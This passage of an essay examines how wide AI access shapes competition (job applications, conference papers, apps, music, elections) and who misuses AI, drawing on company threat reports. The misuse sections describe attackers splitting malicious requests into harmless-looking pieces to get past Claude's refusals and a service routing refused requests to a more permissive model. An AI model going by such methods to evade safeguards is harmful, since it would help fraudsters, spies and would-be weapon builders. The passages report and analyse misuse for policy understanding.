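Access to AI does most to equalize capability when there is a limit to how well a task can be done, the model does it reliably, and one person's success takes nothing from another's. Examples include translating a letter from the tax office and filling in a benefit form. A poor household with a free model may do these nearly as well as a rich one. This makes the poor household better off in absolute terms and narrows a gap that used to depend on who could afford an adviser.

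People who compete using the same model can still have unequal numbers of agents and unequal skill in directing them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two proposed remedies: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials so that agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would have protected the owner of the folding bicycle, but neither remedy would help a supplier facing a buyer that negotiates with thousands of other suppliers at once.

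Some tasks in fraud defence depend on how the firm's model compares with the fraudster's, and others don't. Judging whether a caller is really the managing director does, so the firm may be fooled if its model is a few months older. Matching an invoice against the firm's own orders is simple enough for an old and nearly free model, and a newer one would add little. An invoice for goods that nobody ordered will fail the check however well the fraudster writes.

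## Where competition goes once everyone has AI

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch explained why people can keep competing, and even compete harder, as their society gets richer. Factories can make a refrigerator for everyone who wants one, but only so many quiet houses fit on a lake. Hirsch introduced the term positional goods for things like these houses and compared the people who want them to a crowd of spectators. One person who stands on tiptoe sees better, but "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." Everyone is then less comfortable with the same view as before, and anyone who stops sees less than at the start.

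Hirsch's main example was education. When more people have degrees but the number of senior posts stays the same, employers can ask for a higher degree, and people have to study longer for a job their parents got with less. He also expected people to spend more of their income on positional goods as they grew richer, since they would already own ordinary goods such as refrigerators. If he was right, cheap AI will push more time and money into contests for rank, because it makes ordinary goods and services easier to get without increasing the supply of positional goods such as lakeside houses.

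The economist Robert Frank argued in *Choosing the Right Pond* (1985) and later books that people put too much effort into such contests because some of the harm falls on others. Suppose the accounts job is worth $20,000 more to each of the hundred applicants than their next best option, each has spent five hours applying, and the chance of success is proportional to the hours spent. A sixth hour raises one applicant's chance from 1% to about 1.2%, which is worth about $40 to her. If she values her time at $20 an hour, she will put in the extra hour. But her gain comes entirely from the other ninety-nine, who together lose the same $40, so the group is worse off by the $20 her hour was worth. Each of the others has the same reason to put in another hour. Frank compares this to pollution, which factories overproduce when they don't pay for the damage, and he has proposed a tax on people's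 spending, with rates that rise steeply the more they spend.

### How much people care about rank

Sara Solnick and David Hemenway tested this concern in a survey they published in 1998. They asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, accepting half the income in order to earn more than others. Far fewer chose a shorter holiday in order to have more holiday than others.

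Later surveys had similar results. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005) found that Costa Rican students cared more about rank in cars and houses than in holidays and insurance, though they cared somewhat about rank in all four. In a representative Swedish sample, Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson (2007) found that people cared a lot about how their income and cars compared with other people's, but might not care at all about how their leisure compared.

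The respondents made hypothetical choices with no real money at stake. People can also want a higher rank for practical reasons, since someone who earns twice as much as his neighbours can outbid them for the house on the lake. We therefore can't tell from the surveys whether people were motivated by envy or by wanting scarce things, but equal gains would disappoint them either way. If the difference between income and leisure is real, people who take their gains from AI as free time should compete less than people who take them as money.

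### Different ladders

People don't all have to compete at the same things. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people can base their self-esteem on many things, and that a society does best when its members don't all agree on which ones count. A woman who is an average bookkeeper may be the best alto in her choir. Wide access to AI could give people more ways to stand out. Someone who could never program can now make a game for the two hundred people who share her interest in canal boats, and be well known among them.

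This reply works better for esteem than for jobs and houses. The alto still needs an income, and her standing in the choir won't help her outbid other buyers for a house. A losing Senate candidate may decide he prefers some other contest, but he still won't hold the seat.

Hirsch's image of spectators on tiptoe also leaves out the useful work that rivals sometimes do. For example, a student who stays at university longer to beat other applicants may learn something. How much effort is wasted depends on what people produce while they compete and who has to deal with it afterwards.

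### Job applications

Employers used to learn something about applicants from cover letters, partly because writing one took effort. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how such a signal works. Suppose a capable programmer can read a job description and write a fitting letter in twenty minutes, while a weaker one would need two hours. If each thinks the job is worth an hour's effort to apply for, only the capable programmer writes the letter, so the employer can learn from it even if he doesn't care about the letter itself. Once both can get the same letter from an AI model in a minute, he can learn almost nothing from it about which programmer is more capable.

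Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied job applications on Freelancer.com, where programmers around the world bid for small jobs, mostly for between $30 and $250. They measured how closely each application fitted the job and, from click data, how long the applicant had spent on it. Before AI models became common, an application that fitted one standard deviation better raised the chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Applicants whose applications fitted well had also spent more time on them and were more likely to finish the job. After AI models became common, employers paid much less for a good fit, and fit no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-fitting ones had taken less time.

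Galdin and Silbert then used data from before AI to simulate the same market if applications gave employers no information about workers. The most able fifth of workers won 19% fewer jobs, the least able fifth won 14% more, and average wages fell by 5%. These figures estimate the effect of losing that information completely while nothing else changes, so they don't describe everything AI has done to the market.

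Jobs stayed scarce, but workers put less effort into writing applications, which a simple reading of Hirsch would not predict. Workers in the simulation competed on price instead. This especially hurt able workers, who tended to have higher costs and couldn't easily underbid the others. Workers' total gains from the market fell by about 4%, even counting the time they saved on writing. Employers gained very slightly, because lower wages roughly made up for weaker hires.

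Employers can also look for other signals. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of cover letters on a freelance platform, found that employers gave more weight to workers' past jobs. This favours people with a track record over newcomers, including the jobless programmer who hoped AI would find him his first foreign client. It also may not identify the best workers. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and everything else visible on a worker's profile explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

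### Conference papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and a paper there helps a researcher get a job. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. If the programme has room for 200 papers, the chance of acceptance falls from 25% to 12%.

The organisers had expected this. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that submissions had risen by 50% at one related conference and 66% at another, and had gone from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year at a large machine-learning conference. It attributes the increase to AI tools that make it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. People who submit such papers might be unable to answer basic questions about their own results, which defeats one purpose of a conference.

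Many of these papers may well contain real advances, so the extra effort isn't all wasted, even if the number of places on the programme stays the same. But correct results are no longer scarce, while expert attention is, and so are people who can explain what a result means. STOC's committee has 99 members. If three of them read each paper, each member has about 50 to read, compared with 24 if there were 800 submissions. Much of this burden falls on reviewers and on authors whose good papers get a hurried reading.

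The conference tried to limit submissions. Each author may appear on at most five, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors must also send a 20–30 minute video in which at least one of them presents the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Before the deadline, the organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new rules. With the rules in place, they received slightly more than 1,600. This doesn't show that the rules failed, because nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

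### Software that few people use

AI has increased the amount of code far more than the amount of software people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using all the available kinds of tool, including agents that work alone, raised the number of code changes developers saved by 180%, but the number of projects they worked on by only 50% and the number of finished versions they released by only 30%.

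Most of this drop has little to do with rivalry. Someone has to check new code, and AI has not sped up checking as much as writing. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found the same bottleneck in records from 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes. A programmer who writes ten times as much code therefore leaves part of the extra work to a colleague. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer and his colleagues expect better AI to ease such bottlenecks in time.

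Once software is released, it competes for attention. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. A growing share never reached even a modest audience. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them.

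Developers have responded by competing harder to be noticed. In *Sorry, new developers, it’s vibecodetown* (Six Colors, 2026), Glenn Fleishman, who writes about Apple products, says he gets three to five emails a day promoting a new app, and his colleague Jason Snell gets dozens. If a thousand developers each email the same fifty reviewers, the reviewers have fifty thousand emails to sort and no more time to test apps. Better emails wouldn't help a developer stand out, because everybody can write them now.

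However, Goedecke (2026) presents good evidence on the other side in *AI is driving a boom in modestly successful software projects*, which compares about twenty marketplaces before and after coding agents became common in mid-2025. In many of them, the number of new projects that found a modest audience roughly doubled, while the number of big hits did not grow. For example, a screen reader for blind people had just over twice as many new add-ons with more than a thousand downloads. Those add-ons help blind users regardless of which projects become the biggest hits. Google's app store and a few others did not show this pattern. Most of Goedecke's examples are add-ons and game modifications. People searching for an add-on may already know what they need, which would give a useful one a better chance of being found than an app in a huge general store.

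### Music for nobody

Music shows the gap between supply and attention most clearly. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reported in July that AI-generated tracks had for the first time passed half of daily uploads to Deezer, a French streaming service. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reported that by October Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day. Yet these tracks make up only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent. If AI tracks account for 2% of streams and 85% of those are fake, real listening to AI music is 0.3% of all streams.

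The share is low partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. It had excluded more than 42 million of them by October, so the figures don't show how much AI music people would choose if the service treated it like any other music. Some listeners don't notice AI music. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, Wendel (2026) reports that 74% of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's data suggest that 57% do.

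When anyone can produce a song, the scarce resource is listeners' time. Besides writing and recording a decent song, a musician now has to get it noticed among tens of thousands of new tracks a day. Deezer has to pay to detect AI-generated tracks, but it also gains influence, because its recommendations have more effect on which musicians earn a living. A music-making tool that is open to everyone can therefore leave musicians more dependent on a few streaming services.

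### Elections and public comments

An election has a fixed number of seats, and the time voters are willing to give to politics is roughly fixed too. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that spending on such ads in the US midterms was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level. Republican-affiliated groups accounted for about 90% of it. Campaigns would have spent much of the $187 million on other ads, and some used AI only to replace stock footage, so the figure overstates the extra effort. Cheaper production can still raise total effort if campaigns use the savings to make more versions of each ad, which gives voters more to sort through.

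Citizens and companies also compete to influence officials between elections. *Is AI Good for Democracy?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes an arms race in which people use AI to write comments on proposed rules and agencies use AI to read them. By one estimate, people had used AI for a fifth of public submissions to the US consumer finance regulator by 2025. One benefit is that AI helps people without time or legal training write specific comments, which are harder for agencies to dismiss than vague ones.

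Honest comments can add to the problem too. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that officials have treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the sender cares about an issue. A letter written by AI is no longer good evidence of that, even when a real person sent it and broke no rule. Checking identities doesn't solve this. A million acceptable submissions can still overwhelm an agency, which hurts the people whose comments nobody reads properly.

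### When rivalry turns into predation

Most of the competition described so far is wasteful at worst. A developer who launches an app nobody needs wastes some of his own time and a reviewer's, but he doesn't exploit anyone. The same contests also have dishonest versions.

| Contest | Rivalry | Predation |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Polishing a truthful application | Sending a stand-in to the online interview |
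| Research | Submitting five correct papers that AI helped to write | Inventing the results |
| Software | Launching another note-taking app | Buying false ratings or stealing users' data |
| Music | Uploading a thousand songs | Having bots play them to collect royalties |
| Elections | Making fifty versions of a truthful ad | Faking a speech by the other candidate |

Music is the clearest case among these contests. Streaming services commonly divide a pool of money among artists according to how often people play their songs. A fraudster can upload thousands of AI tracks and have bots play each a few hundred times, which attracts less notice than playing one song a million times. If he goes undetected, his share comes out of other musicians' earnings. With the figures above, fake plays of AI tracks would be 1.7% of all streams, so fraudsters could take up to $1.7 million from a pool of $100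 million.

This only partly supports the claim by critics of wide access that people who want to be ahead turn to harm. Many of these fraudsters probably want money and don't care about outranking musicians. They can cheat because the money depends on a count of plays, which software can fake. A conference where experts judge each paper is harder to cheat this way.

Political contests fit the critics' claim better. Schneier and Sanders recall that in 2017 American broadband providers secretly arranged millions of fraudulent comments against regulation of their own industry. A 19-year-old student responded with millions of comments on the other side. Rivalry had led even well-off companies to use deception, and they did it with software far more primitive than today's AI.

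AI has made some political deception cheaper and more convincing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe AI-generated phone calls in Joe Biden's voice that reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024 and urged them not to vote in the primary. In the 2026 midterms, one ad contained a fabricated monologue by a candidate for the Senate in Texas. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) cites a Wesleyan Media Project count of 220 videos that campaigns had made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose it. Not every undisclosed use of AI deceives voters, though, since an AI-generated picture of a farm at sunset doesn't mislead them about anything important.

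These cases show that comfortable rivals sometimes cheat and that AI can help them, but not how often rivalry leads to cheating. Measuring that would require counting honest competitors too, and nobody has done so across these contests.

### Limits on entries

The simplest remedy is to limit how many papers each person may submit. STOC's limit of five papers per author stops one person from submitting fifty, but it does little when many people each submit one more. If 800 people who used to submit one paper each now submit two, the total doubles and no one comes near the limit. The rule can also hurt people who didn't cause the problem. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out that a student may lose a place because her adviser has already used his five.

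Limits also depend on identifying the people they apply to. A conference that requires authors to show their faces can count papers per person. A music service can limit uploads per account, but a fraudster can open more accounts. Deezer instead limits the attention AI tracks get by leaving them out of recommendations. In July it announced that it would also delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks nobody had played for months. Deleting unplayed songs hardly affects listeners, though it may hurt human musicians who haven't yet found an audience.

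### Costlier signals

Another approach is to ask for something that AI can't do easily. A good signal has to be easier to produce for the people it is meant to identify, as the cover letter once was for capable programmers. STOC's video meets this condition reasonably well, because someone who understands her proof can explain it after a day's preparation, while someone who got it from a model with a few prompts might need weeks to learn enough. A high submission fee would not meet it, because the fee is easiest for the rich to pay.

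Even if the videos are a good signal, they take a lot of time to make. If each one takes a day, 1,665 submissions a year require more than four and a half years of work, with no weekends off, mostly from authors who already understood their papers. Fortnow also worries that judging the talk will hurt people who aren't native speakers of English. The signal may not last, either. He thinks an AI-generated video of an author explaining the paper would be prohibitively expensive "at least for now", but the price of a fixed level of AI ability has been falling fast.

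The people who receive the entries can also use AI, as STOC allows its reviewers to do. Each entry then takes less work to read, but people may submit more of them. Schneier and Sanders write that Brazil's courts adopted AI to help sort cases, then faced a growing number of cases filed with AI. They add that AI companies profit from these races whichever side is ahead.

### Lotteries

Awarding grants by lottery removes the reward for being slightly better than the next applicant. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some research grants this way since 2013, and the British Academy began doing so for small grants in 2022. Reviewers first reject the applications that aren't good enough, and the winners are drawn at random from the rest. Polishing an application that is already good enough doesn't improve its chances, so applicants have less reason to do it.

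But a lottery rewards people who enter more often. In the US lottery for skilled-worker visas, a worker entered by several employers used to have several chances. According to US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the 2023 draw had about 759,000 eligible entries, and more than half were for people entered more than once. The next year the agency gave each worker one chance regardless of how many employers entered them, and eligible entries fell to about 470,000. A lottery therefore works best with a limit on entries per person and an identity check.

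A lottery also discards some information about the candidates. Galdin and Silbert's simulated market, in which employers could hardly tell good workers from bad ones, shows the harm in losing it. That loss may be acceptable for small grants when all the proposals are sound, but few patients would want a hospital to choose its surgeons by lottery.

### Tests in person

Employers who can't trust what applicants send can watch them work instead. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Google, Cisco and McKinsey had brought back in-person interviews, partly because candidates were using AI to cheat in online ones. Meeting in person makes it harder for candidates to send a stand-in or read answers from a hidden screen. It also limits how many jobs one person can seriously apply for, because each interview takes time to attend.

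In-person requirements are hardest on people who live far away, care for children or can't afford the fare. The jobless programmer whom AI helped reach clients abroad would lose that access again if he had to appear in person. A small paid trial would suit him better. He might give the task to an AI agent, but if the code works and that is all the client needs, it may not matter who wrote it.

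## Who misuses AI, and for what

AI companies publish accounts of customers they have caught doing harm, and these show much about what such people want. But nobody has counted how many job applicants, musicians or political campaigns go from competing with AI to cheating with it.

### What the companies can see

The fullest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas. One area is surveillance, much of it by or for governments. The table shows the number of cases in the other six.

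| Area | Cases | People behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Covert propaganda | 9 | Governments, state media, political groups and firms that sell influence |
| Copying of AI models | 7 | Chinese AI companies |
| Cyber operations | 6 | Three groups after money, two engaged in espionage, one political activist |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | Engineers, researchers and buyers in China, Russia and Yemen |
| Biology | 5 | Scientists, several with state support |
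| Scams and fraud | 1 | An app studio in China |

Fraud appears only once in the table, although it must be far more common than missile design. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and acknowledges that they aren't typical, so they show the range of motives but not how common each one is. The biology cases may not be misuse, because the same research could lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

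A larger and less selective set of cases comes from Anthropic, which examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a law firm's summary, Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), about 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to write malware and similar tools. This shows what people did with AI but not why, since a spy and a thief may need the same malware.

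Each company also sees mainly what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the people the company banned were increasingly using several companies' models. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may leave no trace with any company. Google can see somewhat more because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on those investigations as well as on the use of Google's own model, Gemini. All of these reports leave out the people nobody caught. Spies are probably better at hiding than a jealous former boyfriend, but the companies also look harder for spies.

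### Money

Organised fraud groups pursue profit like any other business. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network based in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams. OpenAI notes that such groups rarely keep to one kind of scam. In a passage quoted in Schneier's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026), it describes how this network combined them. For example, operators used a dating persona to win a victim's trust, then offered a fraudulent investment in cryptocurrency or gold. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) had described similar networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, so banning one network's accounts evidently doesn't end this kind of fraud.

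Some of the people who write the scam messages may not have chosen the work. Bîzgă (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks*, reports that the investigation also found signs of human trafficking. Traffickers often recruit with false offers of office jobs, so better jobs at home could make recruitment harder. But such jobs wouldn't help people already held captive or reduce what the organisers earn from each scam victim.

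In a fraud case in Anthropic's report, an app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages, and at least 25,000 real people exchanged messages with more than 4,700 fake profiles. With Claude, the studio needed far fewer workers. If a person can write 500 such messages a day, the same output would have taken about 340 people working every day. The studio still paid some people to appear in video calls and reassure suspicious users. Better jobs might draw those workers away, but the owners could already build working apps, so they had a legal way to make a living.

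Skilled hackers can earn money legally with the same skills, because many companies pay a reward, called a bug bounty, to anyone who reports a security flaw. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. He treated legal work as extra income rather than a replacement for crime, and the difference in pay may explain why. Another group in Anthropic's report hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data from a single break-in, which equals 300 to 500 bounties of $5,000. The group may never have received the money, but even a small chance of such a sum can be worth more than a bounty.

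Anthropic also points out that AI lowers the cost of an attack without much changing the likely payoff, so targets that weren't worth the trouble become profitable. If an attack on a small firm has a 1% chance of bringing in $50,000, it is worth $500 on average. Nobody will spend $1,000 of labour on it, but many might try it if AI cut the cost to $50.

Greater prosperity would therefore weaken this aim mostly among people who take badly paid work in fraud because they have no other work, the group that theories of blocked opportunity describe best. It would deter organisers and skilled hackers less, and they would have more to steal from richer victims. Higher status would probably make little difference to either group, since nothing in these cases suggests that the offenders mainly wanted to outrank anyone.

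Recent reporting describes wide use of AI by attackers, whereas earlier posts on criminal forums suggested that it had changed little. In 2023 the security company Sophos read posts on four such forums and found many users doubtful that AI models were much use to them. A follow-up in early 2025 found only a little more enthusiasm. However, the criminals who like to talk on forums may not be the ones making the most money. In September 2026 John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* also describes attackers who used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours.

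### Advantage for a state or a company

Prosperity does even less to prevent misuse by governments. Anthropic describes an espionage operation, which it links to the Russian state, that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. The operators stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. A country at war values such a kit because it narrows or reverses the enemy's lead. Governments compare their strength with that of their rivals, so they would have the same motive to steal if both sides grew equally richer, and they could pay for more spies.

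People also misuse AI to compete over reputation. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russians set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. OpenAI's earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers four other covert influence operations alongside its scam cases.

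Governments also use AI against their own citizens. One customer, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, used Claude to build the state intelligence service a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. He designed it to get around a law that requires a court order for some records. Anthropic banned his account, but the system runs on the agency's own computers with a local model, so the ban didn't stop it. Two linked Iranian units built similar tools, and one claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a single year. If a government spies on its critics because it feels insecure, giving it higher standing might reduce the spying a little. But a secure government may also spy on its critics, and will find that easier to do.

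People who misuse AI can have ordinary motives. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates in computer engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. Hacking was the career he wanted, and he wasn't shut out of it. A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites that took different political sides depending on the client. The agency might give up such work if honest advertising paid better, but its clients would still want the propaganda and could hire someone else. Most of its roughly 8,900 articles attracted hardly any readers, so spending on covert influence is a poor measure of the harm it does.

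Companies provide some of the best evidence that well-funded rivals will cheat. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, which is a cheap way to catch up. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of secretly distilling Claude through false accounts, and it attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Anthropic is a competitor, so it has an interest in calling this theft, and people may reasonably disagree about whether copying a model's answers is wrong. But the services that sell access through false accounts often use stolen credit cards and access keys, and honest customers may have to pay the bill. None of these laboratories is poor, and if Anthropic sold Claude in China, they would need fewer false accounts but would still want to catch up.

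### Politics and ideology

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and their suppliers. He got into at least 14 of the 42 organisations he had listed. From one he took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and he built a site where anyone could look up people connected with the movement he opposed. He did all this in about a month, entirely on access keys stolen from other customers. Anthropic describes no demand for money. More income or status would probably not have changed his mind, unless the status came from his political side winning.

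Violent attackers have used AI as well. On 1 January 2025 an American special-forces soldier set off an explosion outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people, and police said he had used ChatGPT to plan it. He had a steady job in a respected unit and wrote that he wanted to wake the country up. He is only one case, and some violent extremists do resent their place in society. Prosperity and recognition may keep some people from joining a violent group, but they are unlikely to dissuade someone who already expects to die.

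### Spite and sexual abuse

Sexual abuse isn't among the seven areas in Anthropic's report, although it may be one of the most common harms that private individuals do with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Better searching could explain part of this 260-fold rise but is unlikely to explain all of it, and video-generating models improved a great deal in the same year.

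Misuse can grow quickly when an AI tool is easy to access and refuses few requests. In late December 2025, the social network X let users easily edit pictures with its AI model, Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images over the next 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not check whether the people shown had consented, so some of the images may not have been abuse. X later restricted the feature.

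A higher income would probably not have prevented much of this. Most people who make fake nude pictures of a classmate or former partner make no money from it, and each picture takes seconds to produce. Some may want to humiliate a person they envy or feel rejected by, so higher social standing might help in a few cases. Others want sexual gratification or control, which rich people want too. The exceptions are criminals who use such pictures for blackmail, who have the same motives as other extortionists.

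### The wish and the ability to kill many people

The desire to kill large numbers of people is the rarest motive for misusing AI, and it causes the most worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that society has been safe from most would-be mass killers because they lacked the skill. He thinks people with the motive may even tend to lack the ability. Someone who could release a plague is likely to have a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character and a promising career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these. There are rare exceptions, such as Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs by post for nearly two decades. Amodei fears that a powerful AI could guide the loner through the whole process, giving him an expert's ability without the expert's reasons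 for restraint.

Suppose, using invented figures, that in a country of 100 million people, 1,000 would kill on a mass scale if they could, and 10,000 have the skill to do it. If the wish and the skill are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, or one person in every ten such countries. If skilled people are ten times less likely to have the wish, it is one person in every hundred countries. If AI gave the skill to anyone who asked, all 1,000 would have both.

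Most of the objections to Amodei's argument are reasons to think that number is lower. An attacker with instructions still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Suppliers of synthetic genes could refuse dangerous orders, although Amodei cites a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled one containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He takes most seriously the objection that people who want to carry out an attack may not do so even if they are able to. The work could take months, and most disturbed people lack the patience for it. The infection might kill the attacker, and he couldn't easily limit it to the people he hates.

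If such obstacles stop 990 of the 1,000, ten are left. If companies' safeguards stop nine of those, one is left, which is far better than 1,000 but still 100 times as many as before AI, assuming that skill and restraint went together. Amodei also replies that terrorist groups can be very patient, and that someone with this motive only has to succeed once. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk over several years is serious.

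His argument gives some support to the hope that prosperity will reduce harm, since he thinks experts behave well partly because they have a lot to lose. But they may behave well more because of the kind of person who becomes an expert. Someone calm and persistent enough to finish a doctorate in biology would probably have been harmless as a postman too. Giving a violent man even a biologist's salary may therefore do little to make him less dangerous.

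Safeguards stop many attempts at misuse. According to Anthropic, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group building surveillance tools, but refused less reliably when the group split the work into harmless-looking pieces. In northern Yemen, people developing guided missiles with Claude's help had many of their requests blocked, but not all. They test-fired a rocket, but the test seems to have failed. In biology, Anthropic uses a separate program, called a classifier, to block dangerous answers. A researcher planning work on a more dangerous form of bird flu ended up with Anthropic's weakest models, which gave him mostly clerical help.

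Some users go elsewhere when a model refuses them. One service for virologists sent another company's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. The people these safeguards caught were mostly working scientists and engineers, not the loners in Amodei's argument. The reports can't show how many loners gave up after a refusal, because someone who stops asking leaves little to investigate.

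### How much AI helps beginners

Much of Amodei's argument depends on whether AI helps beginners more than experts. In an early test in January 2024, OpenAI had 50 biology experts and 50 students answer questions about biological threats with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. But Amodei writes that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling a person's likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

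Later trials suggest that AI improves beginners' knowledge more than their practical skill. In one study from early 2026, people without specialist training were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems when they had AI. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a harder test in the summer of 2025, in which 153 beginners spent up to eight weeks on harmless laboratory tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so AI may have helped a little. These trials used models that are now old, and Anthropic says it can no longer be sure that its current models would give little dangerous help if they had no safeguards.

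Anthropic found that the operators in several cyber break-ins often didn't understand the systems they had entered and left the details to AI. It concludes that a lone activist and small criminal groups ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. Similarly, Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that Google's researchers see both criminals and state-backed groups using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks.

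AI has not made all attackers equal. In its study of banned accounts, Anthropic found that high-risk attackers now differ from low-risk ones less in technical skill than in how well they get AI systems to work together on a long task. Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported in November that attackers were moving from simple prompts to groups of agents, which people have to learn how to run. Experts gain too. The Chinese-speaking group with the two undergraduates set AI agents to search network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Google has identified an attacker with a working exploit for an unknown flaw, which it believes was developed with AI's help, and may have prevented the planned attack by finding the exploit early. In computer crime, then, AI probably has its largest effect by bringing in people with little skill, while also making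 the best attackers more dangerous. In weapons work, the people Anthropic caught already had the hardware and the expertise, and used AI mainly in place of extra programmers.

### Whether misuse has fallen as access widened

No published figures show that misuse fell because more people got AI. Fraud rose in the first years of widespread chatbots. Americans reported $12.5 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI for 2023 and $16.6 billion for 2024. Complaints fell slightly, from about 880,000 to 860,000, so the average loss per complaint rose from roughly $14,200 to $19,300. In England and Wales, the official crime survey estimated 4.2 million frauds in the year to March 2025, 31% more than a year earlier. The survey includes frauds that victims didn't report to the police, so better reporting can't explain the rise.

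AI may have caused little of this. Cryptocurrency has made it easier to move stolen money, and the scam compounds of Southeast Asia were growing before chatbots became popular. Access to AI may even have reduced some people's motive to commit fraud, which might have risen further without it, but the figures make it hard to argue that this effect outweighed everything else. The American survey is more reassuring, since it detected no rise in cyber incidents during the summer of 2026, though it also found no fall.

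The number of accounts that companies ban is an even worse guide to misuse. Suppose a company bans 900 accounts for fraud one year and 1,080 the next, while its users increase by a third. Bans per user have fallen by 10%. If the company caught 30% of fraudsters in the first year and 45% in the second, the number of fraudsters fell by 20%, from 3,000 to 2,400. But if it caught only 20% in the second year, because fraudsters had learned to hide, the number rose by 80%, to 5,400. Companies don't know what share they catch, so they can't tell from bans whether fraud rose or fell.

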